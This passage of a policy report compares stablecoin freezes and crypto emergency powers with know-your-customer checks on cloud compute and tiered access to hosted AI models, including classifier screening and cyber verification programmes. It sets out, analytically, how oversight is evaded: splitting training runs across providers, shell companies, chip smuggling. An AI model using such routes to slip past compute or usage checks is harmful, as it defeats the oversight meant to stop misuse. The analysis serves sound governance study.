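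They then dropped shared infrastructure, such as exchanges' deposit addresses, where a transfer reveals little about any one person's intentions. They also dropped addresses that had never held the stablecoin, because those had nothing to move. The final dataset had 1,990 USDT and 123 USDC addresses.

The issuers froze $1.41 billion of USDT and $108 million of USDC at these addresses. But 146 of the USDT addresses (7.3%) and 23 of the USDC addresses (18.7%) were empty when the freeze took effect. Another 250 USDT addresses and 7 USDC addresses held less than $1,000, so roughly one freeze in five caught little or nothing.

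The percentages don't establish that Circle is slower than Tether. The USDC figure is based on 23 addresses, and the filters removed almost two-thirds of the original USDC list. Circle also waits for formal legal triggers, which may give suspects more warning. Wu and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they can't see when either company decided to act.

An empty wallet is also weak evidence of evasion. Thieves tend to move money quickly whether or not they expect a freeze, and an ordinary trader's wallet may be empty on any given day. An issuer might also freeze a wallet it knows is empty, to stop the owner using it again. But the headline figures also omit some cases where most of the money left before the freeze, because a wallet that once held $5 million doesn't count as empty if it still had $2,000 when it was frozen.

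To better infer intent, Wu and colleagues grouped transfers less than 107 seconds apart into episodes. They kept the episodes that moved at least $1,000 and at least 10% of the available money, and measured how long before the freeze each one ended.

| Time before the freeze | USDT episodes | USDT moved | USDC episodes | USDC moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 minutes | 9 | $26 million | 0 | $0 |
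| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 494 | $151 million | 10 | $30 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,232 | $1.55 billion | 99 | $76 million |

Wu and colleagues excluded from this analysis any USDT that left more than 88 days before the freeze, as too loosely connected to it. About 90% of the USDT in the table left more than a day before the freeze. Some of this was surely flight by people who sensed the risk early, which is how Wu and colleagues read it. But the 6,232 episodes in the last row came from only 517 addresses, or about twelve each, which looks more like regular business than repeated escapes. Money that passed through several addresses that were all frozen later could also be counted more than once.

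Their evidence on where the money went is even weaker. They conclude that evaders care more about cashing out than about anonymity, because $309 million went to exchanges that follow compliance rules and only about $40 million to mixers and similar services. But 88% of the $4.05 billion they traced went to addresses they couldn't categorise. Money that reaches a compliant exchange also isn't necessarily lost, since the exchange knows its customer and can freeze the account.

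### The race between freeze and transfer

A freeze on a public ledger is a transaction and has to wait to be processed like any other. Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks. Whoever assembles a block chooses the order, and generally puts the transactions that pay the highest fees first. If a freeze and a transfer meant to avoid it are both waiting, the one with the higher fee may well be processed first, even if it arrived later.

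In one case, the issuer's freeze waited for more than three hours because its fixed fee had become too low. After 22 minutes, the holder submitted a transfer of 100,000 USDT with a much higher fee, and it went through within ten seconds. Eight other USDT freezes failed outright between October 2021 and February 2024 because the issuer hadn't allowed enough to pay for running them.

The nine last-minute USDT episodes in the table had a median value of $3.8 million, compared with less than $70,000 for the earlier ones. That count misses some cases in which a transfer and a freeze competed to be processed first. The 100,000 USDT escape was such a case, but it is in the next row because the freeze took effect hours after the transfer.

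USDT holders and Tether have both learned to hide pending transactions from each other by sending them directly to the firms that assemble blocks. Holders were doing this by October 2023, and Tether followed about fifteen months later.

Tether's internal safeguards also add delay. Several people must approve a USDT freeze, and the first approval appears on the public ledger before the freeze takes effect. Wu and colleagues found 116 cases in which holders moved funds during this gap, totalling $73.7 million, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. AMLBot puts the losses at about $78 million since 2017. Tether replied that requiring several approvals prevents one person from freezing funds alone. That aim is reasonable, but it does not obviously require letting the holder see the first approval before the freeze takes effect.

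Wu and colleagues also model the race as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on what it spends. In the simplest version the chance equals that side's share of total spending. Let V be the money in the wallet, L the issuer's loss if it escapes (mostly legal penalties), and I and H the amounts that the issuer and the holder bid. Leaving out fixed costs, the expected payoffs are:

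- Issuer: L × I/(I + H) − I
- Holder: (V − H) × H/(I + H)

The issuer pays its bid whether or not the freeze succeeds, while the holder pays only if the money escapes. Suppose a wallet holds $1 million and the issuer faces a $2 million penalty if the money escapes. At the point where neither side gains by changing its bid, the issuer spends about $489,000 and freezes the money 57% of the time. If the penalty rises to $10 million, the issuer spends about $1.66 million and succeeds 79% of the time. A larger penalty makes the freeze more reliable, but it can also make the issuer spend more than the wallet holds.

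Actual spending has been far lower. The median privately submitted escape paid only 4% more than the typical fee in its block. Of the 131 escapes that went through specialised trading services, nine included a direct payment to a block producer. Wu and colleagues give the size of only one of these payments, which was just over $100. The model describes where incentives could lead if races became common, but so far they are rare.

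Slow decisions look like a much bigger problem than slow transactions. In May 2025 US authorities named Huione, a Cambodian financial group, as a money-laundering concern. A wallet linked to Huione then sent at least $1.4 billion of USDT in a matter of weeks ending in mid-October, according to *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, an investigation by ICIJ, a consortium of journalists. That is about as much USDT as Tether froze over almost eight years in the Wu dataset. Improving transaction fees would not have helped, because the announcement was public and Tether had months to act.

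A freeze can block large sums when authorities and the issuer coordinate. In April 2026 Tether froze $344.2 million in two wallets that the US Treasury attributed to Iran's central bank, according to TRM Labs.

A company running a hosted AI model doesn't have to race users to cut off their access, since it controls which requests get answered. But it could still be as slow to decide as Tether was over Huione.

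### How much has been frozen

Published totals for frozen stablecoins range from $1.5 billion to more than $5 billion. The larger figure comes from a 2025 study by Griffin, Mei and Wang. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) cites that study for freezes of over $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC.

The USDT totals differ mostly because they cover different ledgers. Wu and colleagues covered only Ethereum, where their total was $1.41 billion. AMLBot found a similar $1.54 billion of frozen USDT there on 7 October 2025, plus $1.75 billion on Tron, a rival ledger popular for USDT, for a total of $3.29 billion. AMLBot counted what was still in frozen wallets that day, so it would have missed tokens that Tether had already destroyed or released. A cumulative count above $4 billion is therefore plausible. Tether's own total had reached $4.4 billion across 2,300 cases by April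 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Tether Freezes $334 Million in Stablecoins Linked to Illegal Activity*.

The estimates of frozen USDC conflict. Wu and colleagues found $108 million and AMLBot found $109 million, about a tenth of the figure attributed to Griffin. AMLBot also found almost no further USDC freezes on Tron. Griffin and his co-authors may have counted funds that Circle froze and later released, or used a broader definition. Until someone explains the difference, the lower figure is safer to use because two separate counts support it.

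None of these totals measures how much crime the freezes prevented. But Griffin and his co-authors conclude that freezes and money-laundering enforcement "have been costly to criminals", according to DL News' *Market structure bill risks creating an ‘illicit finance superhighway’ for DeFi*. Their most striking number, a 60% fall in Tornado Cash's monthly volume, followed sanctions on the service itself, so it is better evidence of the effect of sanctions than of freezing individual wallets.

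### Who intervenes, and how widely

In nearly all stablecoin freezes, a single company acts against a single address. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied a wider range of emergency powers. They collected 705 cryptocurrency failures and attacks from 2016 to 2026, and set aside 104 that no emergency control could have stopped, such as the collapse of the Terra currency. They found interventions in 130 of the remaining 601, and could verify the timing and outcome in 52 of those.

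They sort interventions by scope (how much gets stopped) and by authority (who can stop it). A protocol here is a set of programs that provides a service such as lending, and a module is one of its features. The grid below gives an example of each combination.

| Scope | A few key holders | An appointed body | A vote or community decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | BNB Chain halted, 2022 | Poly Network's validators coordinate, 2021 | Ethereum reverses the DAO theft, 2016 |
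| One asset | Tether freezes Venezuelan oil funds, 2026 | Gnosis board stops tokens leaving, 2025 | Yearn approves destroying stolen tokens, 2025 |
| One protocol | Balancer pauses some pools, 2025 | Aave's guardians can pause it | MakerDAO's shutdown system, now withdrawn |
| One module | Compound pauses price feeds, 2021 | Liqwid pauses a market, 2025 | MakerDAO restricts USDC swaps, 2023 |
| One account | Sonic freezes an attacker, 2025 | Flow restricts 1,060 addresses, 2025 | Sui votes to recover stolen funds, 2025 |

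Key holders contained an incident in a median of about 30 minutes. Appointed bodies took roughly 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks. The gap between the first two is smaller than one might expect, and an extra half hour or so could be worth accepting if it means several accountable people must agree before they shut something down. Neither key holders nor appointed bodies would be fast enough at these speeds to stop an attack that finishes within a single transaction.

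Elem and Talmon turn this trade-off into a formula. For each possible design,

expected cost = cost of concentrated power + Σ probability of attack × (time to contain × rate of loss + disruption),

where the sum runs over the types of attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that drains $2 million an hour. Key holders who respond in 30 minutes limit the loss to $1 million, while a council that needs 75 minutes lets it reach $2.5 million. The faster design saves an expected $150,000, so it is worth having only if people would pay less than that to avoid trusting a few key holders. Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can observe that last amount with much confidence.

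The formula also treats disruption as a single shock, however long the pause lasts. That may be acceptable for a token paused for an afternoon, but it would not suit a suspended AI model, because businesses that rely on the model lose more each day it is off.

The success rate was 87.8% for votes, 54.4% for appointed bodies and 38.0% for key holders. The figure for votes is weak evidence that slow democratic decisions work best, because it comes from five cases, several of them about recovering money that someone had already frozen. When thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, validators froze $162 million by refusing to process the thieves' transactions. A later vote authorised the return of the money.

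Elem and Talmon found that narrow interventions did no worse than broad ones. Actions against an account or module had a median success of 25.8% and took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 10.0% and 114 minutes for actions against a whole protocol or network. Mean success was almost the same, at 43.5% for narrow interventions and 40.4% for broad ones. Success seems to mean the share of the threatened money that was saved, so even the typical narrow intervention came too late to save most of it.

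This is encouraging for anyone who would rather suspend one user than a whole service, but it is weak evidence. There are only 52 cases, and people may choose broad measures when an attack is already out of control. The categories also overlap, since Elem and Talmon list Tether's freezes of particular addresses both as actions on an asset and as actions on an account. They also didn't measure the harm to bystanders directly, but assumed that broader interventions cause more of it, which is very likely true.

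A freeze can also fail if it blocks only some ways of moving tokens. In November 2025 the Sonic network froze an attacker's accounts within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the money. The freeze stopped the accounts from sending tokens directly, but the attacker used signed permissions to move them through another address that wasn't frozen. An AI company could make the same mistake by closing a suspect's account while leaving its access keys active.

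## Checking who rents computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most AI developers rent them because running their own data centres would cost too much. The cloud company that owns the chips can refuse a customer, much as a broker can refuse an investor, and it can cut off one it has already accepted.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Microsoft called for customer checks in AI development in 2023. Later that year, Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea into a full scheme for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips.

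The scheme would apply only to customers whose total use of compute reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount that OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, which they thought had cost $50 million, so only a handful of projects would have qualified. Suppose a company called Larch rents chips for a large project:

1. The provider counts Larch's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), as it already does for billing, and converts them into operations. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold tell it to start the checks.
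2. Larch supplies its incorporation papers and the names of its directors. It also identifies everyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control, with their birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers.
3. The provider compares these details with government registries, asks roughly what the compute is for, and finds out whether Larch will sublet any of it.
4. If Larch reaches the threshold without passing, the provider ends its access. Either way, the provider keeps a record of the decision.

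The provider would also report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs include appearing on a sanctions list, having unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. A report alone wouldn't end the rental, but the government could order the provider to pause or stop it. Foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List would need a licence to rent above the threshold.

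Most customers would therefore never need the government's permission. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and wanted the reports to show whether tighter limits were necessary. Their scheme supports having someone check large customers in advance, but gives little support for having a public authority approve each one.

They preferred controls on rental to controls on chip sales because a provider can shut off a rented chip at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported one. But shutting off a chip only prevents further work. If the provider stops Larch's training run at 80%, and Larch has saved copies of the partly trained model, Larch needs somebody else's chips only for the last 20%.

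### What became law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers, however little they rented, but not their American ones. This requirement was based on a 2021 presidential order against foreign hacking. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the rule.

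In January 2025, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended chip licensing worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule required some chip buyers to certify that they wouldn't pass the compute on to other countries, including by renting it out, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

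A Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could usually rent them legally in a third country. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. By August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had prompted the US government to start mapping these rentals (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

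The result was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Officials decide licence applications case by case. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

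The cut-off is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The cut-off equals about 760 H100s. The diffusion rule's exemption for small orders, which Faegre Drinker (2025) gives as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, allowed about 1,700 H100s.

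A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying its chips also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that centres networked to work as a unit are counted together. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Like the SEC's September order on tokenised shares, the rule took effect before the public could comment.

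Congress is considering its own measures. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for BIS's authority over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it as upcoming legislation in December. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Two senators introduced four more bills in August, some on export controls, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

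| Measure | Whom it would check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Anyone renting enough to train a frontier model | Not US law |
| Customer-identification rule | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised |
| AI diffusion rule | Buyers of advanced chips worldwide | Rescinded in November, never enforced |
| Remote-access rule | Large customers from China and other embargoed countries | In force |
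| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on the rules BIS would write | Passed the House only |
| Cloud Security Act | Customers whom a cloud company suspects | Introduced in June |

No country appears to require government approval for every customer who rents a large amount of compute. The American remote-access rule comes closest, since a big Chinese customer's access now depends on an official's decision, but the supplier holds the licence, which covers chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* also set up a way to approve data centre operators in advance. This resembles licensing a broker, because the Bureau approves the operator rather than each of its customers.

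### Splitting a training run

The best-known compute threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and California uses it to define a frontier model in its AI safety law. If each chip performs an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, then a run of that size takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

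On 10,000 chips, that takes about 289 days. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million, and nobody spends that much with a cloud company anonymously.

Suppose Larch splits the run equally among four providers. Each sees 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold and well below Egan and Heim's first warning at 50%. They expected splitting to be unattractive because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections between chips. That is a good reason not to use four providers at once, but Larch could use them one after another. It could rent 10,000 chips from the first for 72 days, then copy the partly trained model to the second and continue there. Larch would lose some time in each move, but it wouldn't need a fast connection between providers.

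A developer could stay below a reporting threshold for computing power by splitting its work across several cloud companies, as some bank customers do with cash deposits. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so someone with $36,000 might avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of four days. US law makes this a crime, called structuring, even when the money was obtained legally. No equivalent offence appears to exist for computing power. Developers may also have good reasons to use several cloud companies, such as price or a shortage of chips, so a ban on splitting work would need to depend on intent.

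Someone has to add up the four parts to detect the split. Each provider could report its large customers to a common body, giving each customer's ultimate owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates. The reporting level would have to be far below the threshold. If providers report every customer who reaches 10% of the threshold, a customer would need more than ten providers to complete the run unnoticed.

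Egan and Heim suggest a more private method, private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. It works only if both companies use the same identifier for each customer. If a customer rented through four subsidiaries with different names, they would not match unless each provider had recorded the parent company. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals would be exchanging information about their biggest customers, although US authorities have accepted similar sharing about cybersecurity threats. Banks already have legal protection when they share suspicions about money laundering. The Cloud Security Act would protect reports to the government, but a provider that sees only one of a project's four parts has nothing suspicious to report if that part looks ordinary.

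A tokenised bond doesn't have this problem. The issuer in the earlier example could cap each investor at 100 bonds because one table listed every bond. No such table exists for chip-hours, and building one would mean persuading competing companies in several countries to contribute to it.

The remote-access rule handles splitting a little better, because it adds up linked data centres. It also measures how much computing capacity a customer has at one time, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold counts total operations. At the speed assumed above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. But four unrelated data centres could each rent the same Chinese company 700 H100s without reaching the rule's limit.

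Thresholds also go out of date. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in training to double every six to twelve months. At that rate it grows 8 to 64 times in three years, so a threshold set at the level of the largest training runs in 2023 would now cover many ordinary projects. More efficient training methods have the opposite effect, because a developer can get the same capability from less compute and stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, which the SEC failed to do with its wealth test for investors.

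### Customers who only run a model

A training threshold does not cover anyone who rents chips to run an existing model. Egan and Heim left this use, known as inference, out of their scheme.

As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) for each token (a short piece of text) it produces. An open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would therefore need about 2 × 10^20 operations to produce a billion tokens, enough to fill several thousand books. That is 1/500,000 of the 10^26 threshold, and takes about 140 chip-hours at the speed assumed above. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even ten times as many chip-hours would be a trivial expense for a cloud customer.

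The remote-access rule covers inference because it counts computing capacity regardless of how the customer uses it. Even so, 760 H100s running at a tenth of the assumed speed could produce about 13 billion tokens a day from this model, and a group that wants help with a cyberattack needs far less. Lowering the threshold to catch such a group would also cover a huge number of ordinary businesses, and Egan and Heim rejected that because there would be too many reports to be useful. Checks on compute customers can show who might be building a frontier model, but they can't replace developers' checks on the people who use one.

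### Shell companies, subsidiaries and smuggled chips

A shell company can pass an identity check that covers only the company's name. Egan and Heim proposed identifying the company's owners too, but their 25% ownership threshold has the same weakness as the deposit limit. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the threshold, and the provider has to work out who controls the company. Egan and Heim also hoped that a new requirement for US companies to report their owners to the Treasury would help, but the Treasury lifted that requirement in March 2025.

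Foreign subsidiaries have been a simpler route, and until November often a legal one. Legal and illegal routes can be hard to tell apart, as US officials' suspicions about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, show. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia's chips, while *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Smuggling the chips into China would have been illegal throughout, whereas renting them out from Singapore was mostly legal until then. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements.

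Estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary widely. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Even 750,000 could in principle finish the 10^26 run in about four days, if anyone could assemble them in one place and connect them well enough.

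The Information published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alongside a report of more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China linked to a former Megaspeed executive. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 230,000 chips. The three figures cover different periods and routes, so the total remains uncertain, but even the think tank's median equals fourteen clusters of the size in the worked example.

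Customer checks at cloud companies don't stop the use of smuggled chips, because someone who has the chip doesn't need to rent it from a cloud company. A tokenised bond can't be transferred to a holder outside its allowlist, but a chip works wherever someone plugs it in, unless its maker has built in some kind of lock. The remote-access rule is meant to reduce smuggling by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed.

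### How far a cloud company resembles a broker

Few companies can supply enough compute for a frontier model. Egan and Heim's examples were Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle, all of which can afford a compliance department. An order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, so the provider has usually met the customer and checked that it can pay. In these respects, compute providers are comparable to brokers.

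Checking customers is a weaker control where the cloud provider and the customer are the same company. Google trains its models on its own machines, so if Google Cloud ran the check, Google would be approving itself. Egan and Heim suggested extending record-keeping to such in-house use, but left the details open. Smaller data centre companies are also a problem, as the suspicions about Megaspeed suggest, because a determined customer needs only one careless provider.

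A cloud company also has limited means of knowing what a customer is using its machines for. It knows how many chips the customer has, how long they run and how they are connected, and from this it can sometimes guess whether the customer is training a model or running one. It normally can't look at the data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to prevent them from doing so. A broker doesn't know its clients' intentions either, but it mostly has to establish facts about them, such as their wealth or whether they are on a sanctions list. With AI, the danger often depends on the project. A respectable laboratory could use the same machines to train a weather model or a system for attacking power grids, and an identity check wouldn't distinguish between the two. Customer checks therefore transfer best to rules based on who the customer is, such as the remote-access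 rule.

The legal default also differs, because a permissioned token can't be transferred to a buyer who isn't on the list, while the remote-access rule lets a supplier go ahead unless it knows of a forbidden use. BIS still expects thorough ownership checks and doesn't accept wilful ignorance as an excuse. An honest mistake about a shell company would therefore block a token transfer but not a chip shipment.

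American banks largely ignored their duty to report cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and made customers try harder to evade reporting. Cloud companies could easily ignore a rule for as long if nobody checks whether they follow it.

### Privacy and competitiveness

Customers trust cloud companies with valuable secrets, and requiring the companies to monitor their customers could damage that trust. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can apply the threshold using only billing data, without opening the customer's files or code. This is convincing for counting chip-hours, but less so for their high-risk profile, which could include the origin of the customer's internet addresses, large flows of data to certain countries, and managers' links to foreign research institutions. An innocent company with Chinese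 founders would attract much more scrutiny than its use of compute justified. Protecting privacy by never looking at the customer's work also prevents the provider from confirming what the work is for.

One objection is that customers will move to countries with fewer checks, taking business and influence away from the United States. Egan and Heim reply that a high threshold affects very few customers, who already give their banks the same ownership documents. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, but they were checking vastly more people. Egan and Heim concede that the United States can't act alone for long, and they want other countries to adopt matching rules, with access to American chips as leverage.

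The remote-access rule is the first real test of the objection, although it restricts a group of customers rather than only identifying them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that firm's research, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since BIS issued the rule. Some of that is presumably business the rule was meant to stop. It would be more worrying if lawful customers were turning to other suppliers because they find the paperwork too slow or uncertain, but a few weeks of data aren't enough to show how much of the total comes from each.

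## Checking who may use a model

A group that wants a model's help with a cyberattack needs too little compute to trigger a cloud company's checks. If the developer hosts the model, though, it can check who the group is and refuse individual requests. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, called this approach "structured access" in 2022. He proposed that developers keep control of a model and let people use it without giving them a copy. Users would benefit from its safe capabilities but couldn't reach the dangerous ones, modify the model or reverse-engineer it. Developers now apply the idea more selectively, giving some users capabilities that they withhold from everyone else.

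### Ordinary accounts and a closed programme

Most people who use a hosted model pass only a light check, such as confirming an email address and a means of payment. Developers also exclude customers in some places. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude, its family of models, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Like the American remote-access rule for chips, this restriction depends on who ultimately owns the customer, which is hard to establish through a sign-up page.

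In April 2026 Anthropic decided that light checks were not enough for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for securing critical software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software.

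On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic therefore selected organisations largely by what they had to defend, which an outsider can judge more easily than their intentions.

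### One model, two sets of safeguards

A week later Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model but with different safeguards. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members.

If an ordinary customer asks Fable 5 to write code that exploits a flaw in a web server, a classifier, a separate AI system that screens for dangerous requests, flags the request. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, then answers instead, and the customer is told of the switch. A Glasswing member who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets the stronger model's answer. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch. The classifiers also covered most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

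A buyer of an allowlisted bond either gets the bond or doesn't, whereas Fable 5's design lets the developer admit almost everyone and restrict only some requests. An innocent user therefore loses much less from a mistaken refusal. But the developer has to inspect what people ask. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

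### Applying for fewer safeguards

Security professionals outside Glasswing can now apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* to have some of the safeguards lifted. The program has had three levels since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
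| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Rowan, a hypothetical small penetration-testing firm, applies for Red Team Access. Its clients pay it to attack their systems and report the weaknesses.

1. An administrator at Rowan proves their own identity with a government photo ID and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
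2. Rowan has no major accreditation, so it sends a business registration at least a year old and public information about its services. It also needs two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.
3. Rowan attests that it uses phishing-resistant sign-in, replaces its access keys at least every seven days, controls the devices its staff use and runs background checks.
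4. Anthropic makes the decision. If Rowan already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while the review continues.
5. The administrator switches on access for members of the testing team named in the application. If more than 75 people have it, the whole firm loses access until the number falls.
6. The testers can now get help with writing exploits. Anthropic still forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things, and the biology safeguards stay on.
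7. Anthropic normally retains the firm's traffic and has people review automated warnings. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation of its policies.

Rowan can't use the model for its clients until it gets a separate approval, under which its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work. The Depository Trust Company is less strict, since it lets a broker give a client the keys to a wallet. Anthropic's rule prohibits the most obvious form of resale, but it works only if Rowan follows it.

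OpenAI has been more willing to admit individuals. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests, and planned to verify thousands of people and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels.

An independent researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower level of access. Applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI considers the result of the check, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An approved researcher can turn Daybreak on for a request and get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards.

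Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. It reduces refusals on the flagship too, and offers models specialised for cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from internet addresses on an allowlist. OpenAI forbids members of either level to resell their access or build it into products for customers.

Monitoring continues after approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that examine an answer as the model produces it. In riskier cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model checks the conversation. A warning can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations.

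An individual member who removes the security key can lose approval, and the model then refuses more of their requests, whereas an investor whose approval lapses under ERC-3643 keeps the tokens. OpenAI has also withdrawn approvals in bulk, as a bond issuer can. After finding a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again.

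Biology has its own access programmes. In June Anthropic planned to let selected researchers use the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its cybersecurity safeguards on. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Separate approvals make sense because a virologist rarely needs a model's hacking abilities. Accredited-investor status is much cruder, since it gives access to almost every kind of private offering.

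### When officials chose the users

The US government has repeatedly influenced who gets access. In late April 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. It cited security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing capacity was not a constraint and that talks about adding members were continuing. A month later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, so the objection seems to have delayed the expansion at most.

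The Commerce Department's order of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and the department also influenced which users regained access first. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos models earlier that month. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says roughly 100 companies and federal agencies could return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating over Glasswing's foreign members when the order ended on 30 June.

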